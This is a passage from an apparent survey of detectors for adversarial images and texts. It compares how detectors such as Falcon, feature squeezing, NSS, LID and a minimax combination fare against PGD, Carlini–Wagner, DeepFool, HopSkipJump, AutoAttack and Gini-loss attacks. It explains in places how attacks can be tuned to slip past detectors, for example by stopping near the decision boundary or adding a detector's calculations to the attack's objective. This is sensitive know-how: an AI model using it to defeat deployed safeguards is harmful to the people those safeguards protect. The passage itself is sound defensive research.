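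| Attack | CIFAR-10: recovery | CIFAR-10: logit-layer | ImageNet: recovery | ImageNet: logit-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 0.969 | 0.986 | Above 0.999 | 0.979 |
| Carlini–Wagner with a fixed budget | Above 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| AutoAttack | Above 0.999 | 0.996 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Square | 0.854 | 0.975 | Not tested | Not tested |

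For the Carlini–Wagner row, Yun and colleagues gave the attack a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps, so it isn't the minimum-norm attack that the name usually refers to. They ran FAB only as part of AutoAttack.

Yun and colleagues' L2 test also used larger changes than were needed to fool the classifier on most images. They raised PGD's budget until the classifier got every image wrong, at 0.6, and measured an AUROC of 0.98 for the combined score there. But a budget of 0.2, a third of that, had already cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%. When they varied the L-infinity budget from 0.01 to 0.1, the recovery score generally did worse at the smaller budgets, while the logit-layer score often did better. The combination might therefore cope with minimum-norm attacks, but these results are not enough to tell.

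Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, come closer to testing an explanation. They attach small auxiliary networks to several layers of a classifier and train them on clean images, using a contrastive method that pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. An image that changes class should then stand out more. An existing detector, such as DNR, uses these refined features to decide whether the image is adversarial.

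Mizrahi and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner at zero confidence, but they fixed the constant c rather than searching for the best one, so the perturbations may be larger than necessary. At a limit of 8/255, the version with DNR had an average F1 of 88 against Carlini–Wagner and 95 against PGD, and its F1 was lower against Carlini–Wagner in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The gap ranged from about 1 point for ResNet-50 to 17 for VGG-16, both on CIFAR-10. The average against AutoAttack was 86, so small perturbations can't be the only difficulty for this detector.

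AEAE, an older detector in the same comparison, shows the effect of perturbation size more clearly. It uses an autoencoder and includes the reconstruction error in its detection score. On ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier, doubling the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 raised AEAE's F1 for AutoAttack from 71 to 95. Its F1 for Carlini–Wagner stayed at 67, the score a detector would get by flagging every image. The higher limit allows larger AutoAttack perturbations, but Carlini–Wagner still minimizes the size of its perturbations.

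These F1 scores are optimistic because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 for each combination of attack and classifier. A defender would have to set one cut-off without knowing the attack. Several of the scores for comparison detectors also look wrong, because they are close to zero when a cut-off that flagged every input would have given about 67.

A third approach protects models that describe images in words. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) adds a sparse autoencoder to such a model, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large set (here, 64 of 32,768). The detector finds the 256 features that respond most to attacked images compared with clean ones, and flags any image that activates too many of them.

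The autoencoder's reconstruction error barely differed between clean and attacked images. Counting selected features worked much better, so which features change seems to matter more here than the overall displacement. With a cut-off aimed at 2% false positives, the version that combines three layers caught 91% to 100% of attacked images when the dataset and attack were the same as in feature selection. A single late layer was much less reliable against a new attack. On one set of 100 attacked photographs, it caught 95% when its features were selected using the same attack, but 35% when they were selected using an older one. Features from the first layer of the image encoder, also selected using the older attack, caught 91%.

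All three attacks in this study are transfer attacks, and none minimizes the size of the perturbation. A minimum-norm attack would also be harder to define here, because a written description has no single label to change.

A detector can score well on many attacks without being tested on different perturbation sizes or stopping points. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports about 99.9% accuracy on seven attacks and 99.8% on an eighth, but all eight are in the style of FGSM or PGD. Adding DeepFool to such a test would be easy because the Torchattacks library includes both DeepFool and PGD. Krakover and colleagues used it to run both attacks.

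## Which detectors catch inputs that sit at the decision boundary?

An attacker who makes the smallest change that flips the label produces an image on which the classifier's top two classes almost tie. Most clean images don't produce such a tie, so a detector can use the classifier's uncertainty to catch the attack, however small the perturbation.

### How a near-tie shows

At an exact tie, the two leading classes have equal probabilities that can't add up to more than 1, so neither can be above 0.5. If the predicted class leads the runner-up by m logits, its probability is at most

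1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A confidence detector flags an image when its highest probability is below a cut-off. A stability detector can instead add random noise and see whether the label changes. In a linear two-class model, noise with standard deviation s in every pixel value changes the label with probability

Φ(−m / (s‖w‖₂))

where w holds the weights that determine the lead and Φ is the same function as in the previous section. At a tie this is one half, whatever the strength of the noise. A third kind of detector runs a counter-attack, which means it attacks the incoming image again and measures how little it takes to change the label.

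The table applies all three to the linear cat-and-bird classifier, with weights of equal size and no limits on pixel values.

| Lead in logits | Highest probability | Label changes, noise of 0.01 | Label changes, noise of 0.1 | Counter-attack, change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.3% | 39% | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.88 | Almost never | 13% | 0.002 |
| 4 (the clean photograph) | 0.98 | Almost never | 1.3% | 0.004 |

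Adding weak noise detects only images that are practically on the boundary. Stronger noise detects more images near the boundary but also starts to change the labels of clean images. In this model, ranking images by their highest probability or by the size of the counter-attack gives the same order, because both depend only on the lead. In a real network, the lead falls faster around some images than others, and a counter-attack can detect that difference.

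Softmax also affects detectors that compare probabilities before and after a small alteration, as feature squeezing does. A one-unit change in the logit lead moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 at a tie, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 at a lead of 4. At a lead of 28 it has almost no effect. This helps explain why feature squeezing caught far more HopSkipJump images than PGD images in the eight-detector comparison.

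### Attacking the image again

*Attack as Defense* (2021) introduced A2D, a detector that attacks every incoming image and scores it by the effort required, such as the time or number of steps. A low score suggests an adversarial image. The score substitutes for a direct estimate of robustness, which can be slow to compute. CLEVER, one such estimate, took about 450 seconds for each MNIST digit and 1,150 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image.

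Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, measured how fragile attacked images are. To recover the correct label, they attacked each adversarial image again until its label changed. The table shows average L2 perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the second attack.

| First attack | Size of the first attack | Size of the second attack |
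|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0006 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 |

DeepFool needed a change of 0.196 to fool the classifier on clean images, and about 65 times less to change the label of an image it had already attacked. LocalSearch is a score-based attack that alters a few pixels at a time until the label changes. Its perturbations were by far the largest, yet a second attack a tenth the size of DeepFool's usual one changed the label again. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's perturbations averaged 23, and the second attack needed only 0.0001. A displacement detector and a counter-attack detector could therefore classify the same image differently.

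Random noise also worked better than the linear model predicts. Near a flat boundary, about half the noisy copies should return to the original class. But Morimoto and colleagues took a majority vote over 25 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and, at the best noise strength, recovered the correct label for 97% of DeepFool images. They infer that many adversarial images lie in a narrow bulge of the wrong class, with the correct class on most sides.

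The same study also tested A2D as a detector on CIFAR-10. With the iterated sign-gradient attack BIM as the counter-attack, A2D caught 99.6% of Carlini–Wagner images and 81% of FGSM images, but it wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. With the label-only Boundary Attack as the counter-attack, it caught 97% of Carlini–Wagner images and 52% of FGSM images, and false alarms fell to 3.6%. The detection rates for FGSM may be lower because its single large step can carry an image well past the boundary.

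*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) uses the direction of the counter-attack instead of how much effort it takes. The detector makes a randomly perturbed copy of the input image and finds the nearest clean image of the predicted class. It moves the input and these two images a small gradient step towards each of the four most probable classes, then compares the directions in which the network's features move. The directions tend to agree if the input is clean and to differ if it is adversarial. A random forest trained on attacked images combines the comparisons.

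On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, this detector had an AUROC of 0.998 against the Boundary Attack, 0.997 against Carlini–Wagner and 0.999 against PGD. When PGD also optimised against the detector's scores, its AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.64.

A simpler detector in the same test added random noise once and measured how much the network's output changed. Its AUROC for the Boundary Attack was 0.50, no better than chance, although these images should be very sensitive to noise. The noise may have been too weak, or Wu and colleagues may have measured the change before softmax. In a linear model, the same noise changes the logits by the same amount at the boundary and away from it, so only a change in the label or the probabilities would show that an image is near the boundary. A detector using a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, had an AUROC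 of 0.87.

### Falcon fits the noise to each image

In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) present Falcon, a stability detector for commercial image classifiers. Falcon needs only the labels and confidence scores that the classifier returns, so a third party can run it.

Its design starts from the trade-off in the linear example. In one of the paper's cases, a photograph labelled "soccer" kept its label until the noise strength passed 2.4, while the label of its adversarial version changed at 0.1. Any strength between the two separates them. Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't always leave such a gap, because it also disturbs the parts of a clean image that the classifier relies on. Falcon therefore works as follows:

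1. Choose a pattern. One network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. The difference between the image and its reconstruction is the noise pattern n.
2. Choose a strength. A further network reads the pattern and outputs a single number, σ.
3. Query the classifier twice, once with the image x and once with x + σn.
4. Compare the two outputs and flag the image if they differ too much.

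The reconstruction of a clean image mainly loses fine detail around edges and textures, so the noise mostly doesn't affect the information the classifier needs. When the image is adversarial, the reconstruction also loses part of the perturbation, so the noise falls where the perturbation is. Shen and colleagues trained all the networks on clean images only.

The network that sets the strength learns by minimising

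1/σ + 0.1 · ‖σn‖₂

The first term favours strong noise, which is more likely to disturb an attack, and the second favours weak noise, which is less likely to disturb a clean image. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ = √(10/‖n‖₂). The ideal strength under this loss therefore depends only on the size of the pattern, so Falcon can choose it without any information about the classifier.

The detection score is

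score = flag + (1 − cos)

where flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists of confidence scores. The two parts suit different attacks. Used alone, the flag had an AUROC of 0.94 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.85 for PGD, while the change in confidence had 0.89 and 1.00. PGD often leaves an image too far past the boundary for the noise to change its label, but the noise still lowers the confidence. The combined score reached 0.96 and 0.99.

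The table gives Falcon's detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, in per cent, with ResNet-50 classifiers.

| Dataset | HopSkipJump | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 94.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 89.8 | 98.0 | 92.5 | 91.0 |

Falcon caught attacks that stop at the boundary about as often as attacks that continue past it. The Carlini–Wagner images were made with a confidence setting of 1, so they were slightly past the boundary, and the probability of their top class was at most about 0.73. Shen and colleagues did not test FAB separately.

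The fitted noise accounts for much of this performance. When Shen and colleagues replaced the pattern with Gaussian noise, the detection rate for AutoAttack fell from 94% to 48%. When they kept the pattern but used the same strength for every image, the detection rate was 84% at the best of four strengths.

The older detectors did much worse in this test than in others. A2D caught only 73% of Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10. The stricter false positive rate can't fully explain the gap from Morimoto and colleagues' results, because one of their versions caught 97% with even fewer false positives. Feature squeezing caught 16% of HopSkipJump images and 46% of PGD images, whereas in the eight-detector comparison it caught a larger share of HopSkipJump images than of PGD images. Detectors of the same type can therefore perform quite differently depending on how researchers set up the detector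 and the attacks.

### Tests on commercial services

Shen and colleagues also ran Falcon on image classifiers from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. They attacked 100 photographs from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000, using HopSkipJump, a transfer attack and two attacks that combine transfer with queries.

The paper summarizes Falcon's detection rate as about 80% at a 5% false positive rate. Individual results ranged from 78% to 96%, and from 86% to 96% against HopSkipJump. A detector that uses about 1,000 noisy copies of each image caught 59% to 76% of adversarial images, with false positive rates of 11% to 15%. On Baidu's service, it took about 700 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for Falcon. Falcon's 5% false positive rate represents five of only 100 clean photographs, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

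Falcon needs suitable training images. Trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet data, it caught 84% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 but only 34% on faces. Trained on faces, it caught 16% or less on each of the other datasets. It is also less reliable against adversarial patches, which cover part of a picture with a conspicuous pattern and can push the picture far past the boundary.

Attackers who know how Falcon works can evade it more often. Restricting the perturbation to the regions that matter most to the classifier barely helped them, but adding Falcon's calculations to the attack's objective reduced detection of PGD on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 66%. In the hardest setting, where Falcon's training data covered only some of the classifier's labels, the lowest detection rate was 52%.

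These figures may still be too favourable. When Shen and colleagues raised the adaptive attacker's budget from 8/255 to 75/255, AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. An attacker who can change every value by almost a third of its range should be able to lower AUROC further, so the adaptive attack was probably not very effective.

### Do minimum-norm attacks evade threshold detectors?

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. "Post-hoc" means that they work with an already trained classifier. Each detector computes a different score and applies a cut-off to it. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors.

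| What the detector measures | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Highest logit | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.80 | Above 0.999 | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 16 detectors did better on DeepFool than on PGD, and on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, 14 did. The only exceptions were the two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, which measure displacement.

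Minimum-norm attacks therefore do not evade every kind of threshold detector. They tend to evade a cut-off on displacement, but a cut-off on confidence catches many DeepFool images, although it misses PGD. The attacker had full access to the classifier in both cases.

An AUROC of 0.04 means that PGD images nearly always received higher confidence than clean ones, so flagging unusually high confidence instead of unusually low would give 0.96. As with the gap between the two highest class scores, a single cut-off can't flag both high and low values, so a defender would need two cut-offs and would have to accept false alarms from each.

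### Clean images can be uncertain too

On ImageNet with the ResNet-50 classifier, none of the 16 detectors had an AUROC above 0.66 for DeepFool. The main reason is probably that many clean images are also close to a boundary. For the detector based on the highest probability, AUROC fell as the classifier became less accurate:

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy on clean images | AUROC for DeepFool |
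|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77% | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.61 |

A well-calibrated classifier is right about half the time when its highest probability is 0.5, so it must be wrong at least half the time on clean images whose highest probability is below 0.5. The share of clean images below 0.5 can therefore be at most twice the overall error rate. That limit is about 9% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 46% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. Many networks are overconfident, which would make the actual shares smaller, but a detector can still raise many more false alarms when the classifier is less accurate.

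Some of these false alarms are useful because the classifier gets many of the flagged images wrong. If a person can review these images, flagging them may be worth the effort. If the system rejects them instead, it also loses images it would have classified correctly.

Comparing the classifier's outputs for an image and an altered copy can help, since the two outputs may be similar for a clean image even when the classifier is uncertain about it. Falcon's rates stayed above 92% for all four attacks on the 1,000-class ImageNet data, where the classifier was 79% accurate. But such comparisons can also miss adversarial images. Feature squeezing misses images that an attacker has altered to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, as the next section describes.

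### Attackers who go a little farther

*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when an attack on a text classifier continues past the decision boundary. Attackers fool these classifiers by replacing words or characters, and they usually stop as soon as the label changes. Most of the adversarial texts that existing detectors caught had a small gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities.

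Yin and colleagues continued the same attacks until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset. The table shows detection rates at a 10% false positive rate on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. TextFooler and BAE are attacks that replace words.

| Detector | TextFooler, usual stop | TextFooler, continued | BAE, usual stop | BAE, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
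| Highest probability | 64% | 31% | 45% | 13% |
| RDE, density of features | 63% | 32% | 44% | 20% |
| ADDMU | 67% | 62% | 46% | 51% |

The older detectors became much weaker on the continued attacks, but in most cases they remained better than chance. Yin and colleagues describe them as worse than random guessing because their F1 scores were below 50, which is the score for flagging a random half of the texts. Flagging a random 10%, which matches the false positive rate here, gives an F1 of about 17. RDE's AUROC also stayed between 0.73 and 0.85 in the same tests. The decline varied by dataset, and on Yelp reviews the highest-probability detector's detection rate against TextFooler fell only from 74% to 66%.

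ADDMU, the paper's own detector, combines two measures of uncertainty. The first is how much the classifier's probabilities vary over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. The second is how far the probability of the original prediction falls when random words are hidden. ADDMU converts each result into a p-value, the share of clean texts with a result at least as extreme, and combines the two p-values. It lost little on the continued attacks in the table because a confident prediction can still be fragile. It lost more on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where its rate against TextFooler fell from 69% to 54%.

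Continuing the attacks lowered text quality only slightly. On SST-2, people rated how well the altered sentences kept their original meaning at 3.96 out of 5 for the usual attacks and 3.90 for the continued ones.

If images behave roughly like the linear example, the model becomes as confident in the wrong class as it was in the original photograph's class once the attacker has moved the image about twice the minimum distance. Neither the highest probability nor the size of a counter-attack can then separate the altered image from the original. The displacement detector in that example still catches only 22% of these images at a 5% false positive rate, so a defender using both kinds of detector would miss most of them.

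Real adversarial images may be easier to catch than that, because their surroundings differ from those of clean images. Shen and colleagues estimated distances to the boundary along 1,000 random directions and found that clean images were farther from it than their AutoAttack versions in 95% to 96% of cases, even though AutoAttack had a budget of 8/255. A detector that tests an image's surroundings can use this difference when the confidence score is no longer informative.

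## How does a detector fare when it must catch every attack?

Most studies test a detector on one attack at a time. An attacker who can choose the attack, or try several, needs only one that the detector misses. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) therefore ran several attacks on each image. They counted an image as detected only if the detector flagged every altered version that fooled the classifier.

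Suppose four attacks each alter a cat photograph, and three of the results fool the classifier. The evaluator discards the fourth. If the detector flags only two of the three, the photograph counts as missed. A clean image still gets a single score, as in an ordinary test.

Granese and colleagues grouped the attacks by norm and budget. Each L1 group contains PGD run with four different losses. The L-infinity group at 8/255 contains 12 attacks, with PGD, BIM and FGSM each run with the four losses, and the group at 32/255 adds Square Attack. DeepFool, HopSkipJump, the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner and an attack that rotates and shifts the image are each alone in a group, so requiring a detector to catch every attack in the group makes no difference for them.

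### What the rule does to the numbers

If a detector catches each of four attacks 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it catches all four on only 66% of images. With 13 attacks, the figure is 25%. In practice the misses overlap, so the rate falls less, but results for groups of attacks of different sizes are still hard to compare.

Random scores also give a lower AUROC under this rule. If a detector scored every input at random, all n altered versions would outscore a clean image only 1/(n + 1) of the time, which is 0.2 for four attacks and 0.07 for 13. A detector that gave all versions of a photograph the same score would get 0.5. Granese and colleagues describe KD+BU as worse than a random detector in most settings, but a random detector would also score below 0.5 here.

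### Results on CIFAR-10

The test used a ResNet-18 classifier and five detectors from the eight-detector comparison. Granese and colleagues trained NSS, KD+BU and LID on a single attack, PGD at 8/255. This made detection harder for KD+BU and LID than in the eight-detector comparison, where they were trained on each attack separately.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean without the rotation attack | Lowest AUROC in any group | Clean images flagged when the detection rate is 95% |
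|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 66% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 74% |
| MagNet | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 70% |
| LID | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 82% |
| KD+BU | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 95% |

None of these detectors would be usable at a 95% detection rate, since even the best would flag two-thirds of clean images.

NSS has the highest mean partly because Granese and colleagues give equal weight to the L1, L2 and L-infinity results and to the rotation attack, on which NSS scores 0.89. Without that attack, feature squeezing is slightly ahead.

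NSS also has the lowest score in the table, in the group at 32/255. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* gives separate results for each attack in this group. NSS has an AUROC above 0.99 against PGD, FGSM and BIM with the usual loss, but 0.09 against Square. It rates Square's images as more normal than clean ones, as it did in the eight-detector comparison on CIFAR-10, and Square alone determines its result for all 13 attacks.

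On MNIST, MagNet averaged 0.93 and NSS 0.91, but KD+BU still managed only 0.52.

### Four losses for the same attack

PGD can raise any loss that has a gradient. Let p be the classifier's probabilities for the original image, q its probabilities for the altered one, and y the correct class. The four losses are:

- Cross-entropy, the usual choice: −ln q_y
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)
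- Fisher–Rao distance: 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))
- Gini impurity: 1 − √(Σᵢ qᵢ²)

The second and third measure how far the probabilities have moved from those of the original image, while Gini impurity measures only how uncertain the classifier is. The table shows all four for a two-class model that gives the original image a 0.02 probability of being a bird.

| Bird probability | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Fisher–Rao | Gini |
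|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (original) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.98 | 3.91 | 3.74 | 2.57 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 2.84 | 0.0001 |

The first three losses keep rising after the label changes, so PGD pushes the image deep into the wrong class. Between two classes, Gini impurity peaks when they tie and then falls. With this loss, PGD has the same access to gradients and the same budget but tends to finish near the decision boundary. With ten classes, Gini impurity is highest, at 0.68, when all ten are equally probable, so the attack can raise the loss further by making more classes probable after the first two tie.

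However, Gini attacks fool the classifier less often, because their loss does not depend on which class is correct. At the largest L1 budget on CIFAR-10, they succeeded on 70% of images, compared with 95% for cross-entropy attacks.

Granese and colleagues first showed the effect on a small artificial problem with two clusters of points. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on Gini attacks and 63% on cross-entropy attacks. Training on both gave 80% and 66%.

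### Which detectors do Gini attacks evade?

The L1 results give the clearest comparison because PGD is the only attack in those groups. Each figure is the AUROC averaged over seven budgets on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Fisher–Rao | Gini | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| LID | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
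| KD+BU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| NSS | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| MagNet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Feature squeezing falls from 0.93 to 0.75 when it has to catch all four versions, and the Gini attack accounts for nearly all of the drop. LID drops to 0.51 even though it scores at least 0.69 against each loss alone, so it must miss different versions for different images.

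Feature squeezing does slightly better against all four losses than against Gini alone. This is possible because the two figures cover different images. If the Gini attack fails on a photograph but the other three succeed and the detector catches them, the photograph counts as a success for the detector in the last column but doesn't appear in the Gini column.

Granese and colleagues conclude that detectors trained only on clean images, which they call unsupervised, have difficulty detecting Gini attacks. Their results support this for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 but provide little support elsewhere. MagNet, the other unsupervised detector, performs almost identically against all four losses. On MNIST, feature squeezing averages 0.83 under L1 whichever loss the attacker uses.

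LID scores higher on Gini attacks than on the others under L1 and L2, but lower under L-infinity, where it scores 0.71 on Gini and 0.76 to 0.82 on the rest. The L1 and L2 results are evidence against the suggestion in the eight-detector comparison that LID does poorly on images at the decision boundary.

### Why does feature squeezing miss them?

Gini attacks and HopSkipJump both produce images near the decision boundary, where the classifier is uncertain, yet feature squeezing caught 84% of HopSkipJump images in the eight-detector comparison. Much of the difference between the two attacks disappears when they are run against the same classifier. In the MEAD test, feature squeezing had an AUROC of only 0.76 against HopSkipJump, close to its Gini results. Its AUROC was 0.87 against Carlini–Wagner and 0.66 against DeepFool, so being near the boundary doesn't by itself determine how well feature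 squeezing detects an attack.

Feature squeezing's scoring method may explain why uncertain images are harder to detect here than confident ones. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities after squeezing. If squeezing changes the prediction from 100% bird back to 100% cat, the bird probability falls by 1 and the cat probability rises by 1, for a total of 2. If it changes an even tie between the two to 100% cat, the total is only 1. Some clean images that are difficult to classify will change by similar amounts.

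Gini attacks may have a further advantage over HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and smoothing can easily undo such a small change. A Gini attack can use its whole budget to find a region where the classifier remains uncertain even after smoothing. Granese and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their results at different budgets fit it. Feature squeezing's AUROC for Gini peaks at 0.77 with an L1 budget of 15 and falls to 0.71 at 40, while its AUROC for cross-entropy rises from 0.77 at a budget of 5 to 0.99 at 40.

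That climb contradicts the eight-detector comparison, where feature squeezing got worse as PGD's budget grew. On the ResNet-18 in the MEAD test, squeezing must often have restored the correct label even when the classifier gave the wrong one high confidence. A larger perturbation can therefore help or hurt a stability detector, depending on the classifier as well as the attack.

### Combining detectors that fail in different places

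If detectors miss different attacks, a combination may miss fewer. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) describes a way to combine detectors without knowing which attack the attacker used. The method starts with four small networks that take only the classifier's logits as input. Each is trained to detect PGD images made with one of the four losses, at a budget of 32/255, and outputs a probability qₖ that the input is adversarial.

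The combined probability is a weighted average, Σₖ wₖqₖ. The method chooses new weights for every input, by maximising

H(Σₖ wₖqₖ) − Σₖ wₖH(qₖ), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

H measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer. The method is called minimax because maximising this difference gives the combined answer that minimises the largest divergence from any of the four detectors.

Because there are only two possible answers, the exact solution depends only on the lowest output a and the highest output b. The combined probability q satisfies

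ln(q / (1 − q)) = (H(a) − H(b)) / (b − a)

Suppose three detectors output 0.01 and the fourth, the only one that recognises the attack, outputs 0.99. A plain average would be 0.26, so the attack could be missed. The minimax output is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if three detectors output 0.99 and one output 0.01, so a single mistaken detector can greatly change the result in either direction.

The table compares the combination with NSS, using the MEAD rule on CIFAR-10.

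| Attacks | NSS | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 budget of 40, four losses | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM at 8/255 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| PGD, FGSM, BIM and Square at 32/255 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The combination reaches about 0.81 when averaged as in MEAD, compared with 0.72 for NSS. It improves most on the group that includes Square, where NSS had failed. NSS still does better on the rotation attack and on several L-infinity groups, including those at 8/255 and 16/255, which resemble its training data. Both are close to guessing against Carlini–Wagner.

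Adding feature squeezing as a fifth detector raised the result for Carlini–Wagner from 0.53 to 0.86. The paper reports the five-detector combination only for attacks on which feature squeezing had beaten the original four, so its effect on the other attacks is unknown.

Detection also depends heavily on the size of the training attacks. When the four networks were trained on PGD at 8/255, the combination scored 0.91 on both DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, and HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. When they were trained at a budget of 0.5, those scores fell to 0.56 and 0.64. But on the group of PGD, FGSM and BIM attacks at a budget of 0.25, the networks trained at 8/255 scored only 0.72, while those trained at 32/255 scored 0.96.

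### Why does "detects AutoAttack" say so little?

AutoAttack is the standard package for testing whether a classifier resists attack. Croce and Hein list its four parts in this order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, one run.
2. APGD with a loss based on logit ratios, run towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, also run towards nine classes.
4. Square Attack, one run of up to 5,000 queries.

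The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run. AutoAttack includes no label-only attack.

APGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far. The second part uses this loss, where t is the target class and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits:

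−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Like FAB, this version of APGD is unaffected by rescaling the logits.

Croce and Hein count a classifier as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, so the order of the attacks doesn't affect the count. The order does matter for detection because, as Lorenz and colleagues explain, the package's standard mode runs each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed. An "individual" mode runs every attack on every image.

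Croce and Hein's accuracy figures for each attack show how many images the later attacks would receive. The table converts three of their CIFAR-10 results into counts per 1,000 images, rounded so that the totals agree. The first classifier stands in for an undefended model because its defence gave no protection at this budget.

| Classifier and L-infinity budget | Correct before the attack | Fooled by the first attack | Added by the other three | Fooled by FAB run alone | Fooled by Square run alone |
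|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective 2019 defence, 0.02 | 934 | 932 | 2 | 934 | 49 |
| Adversarially trained network from 2018, 8/255 | 871 | 424 | 7 | 424 | 340 |
| 2020 defence that resists cross-entropy attacks, 8/255 | 935 | 40 | 895 | 935 | 577 |

A detector that caught every image from AutoAttack's first attack and missed everything else would still have a detection rate against AutoAttack of 99.8% on the first classifier and 98.4% on the second. Run alone, FAB can fool the second classifier on 424 images, but in standard mode FAB, Square and the second version of APGD together account for at most seven.

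The first attack doesn't always produce most of the adversarial examples. The second version of APGD can fool the third classifier on every image, so it produces the examples for all 895 images that remain after the first attack, and FAB and Square again produce none. A detection rate for AutoAttack therefore mainly measures detection of one version of APGD or the other, depending on the classifier.

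*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* tests a combined detector on a modified version of AutoAttack, in which the detector must catch every successful adversarial example from AutoAttack's four attacks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, depending on the norm and perturbation budget. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues write that researchers have not explored enough what each part of AutoAttack contributes, even when it is used for its original purpose of testing classifiers.

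Under L-infinity, those scores stayed between 0.76 and 0.79 as the budget rose from 8/255 to 0.5. Against the group of PGD, FGSM and BIM, the same detector's score rose from 0.82 to about 0.95. FAB may explain the difference, since its perturbations don't need to grow with the budget. Square is a less likely explanation because the detector scored 0.91 against it alone at 32/255. The paper doesn't give separate results for FAB or the second version of APGD, so either could be responsible.

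### A fair test across attacks

The problems in these studies suggest a protocol for comparing attacks:

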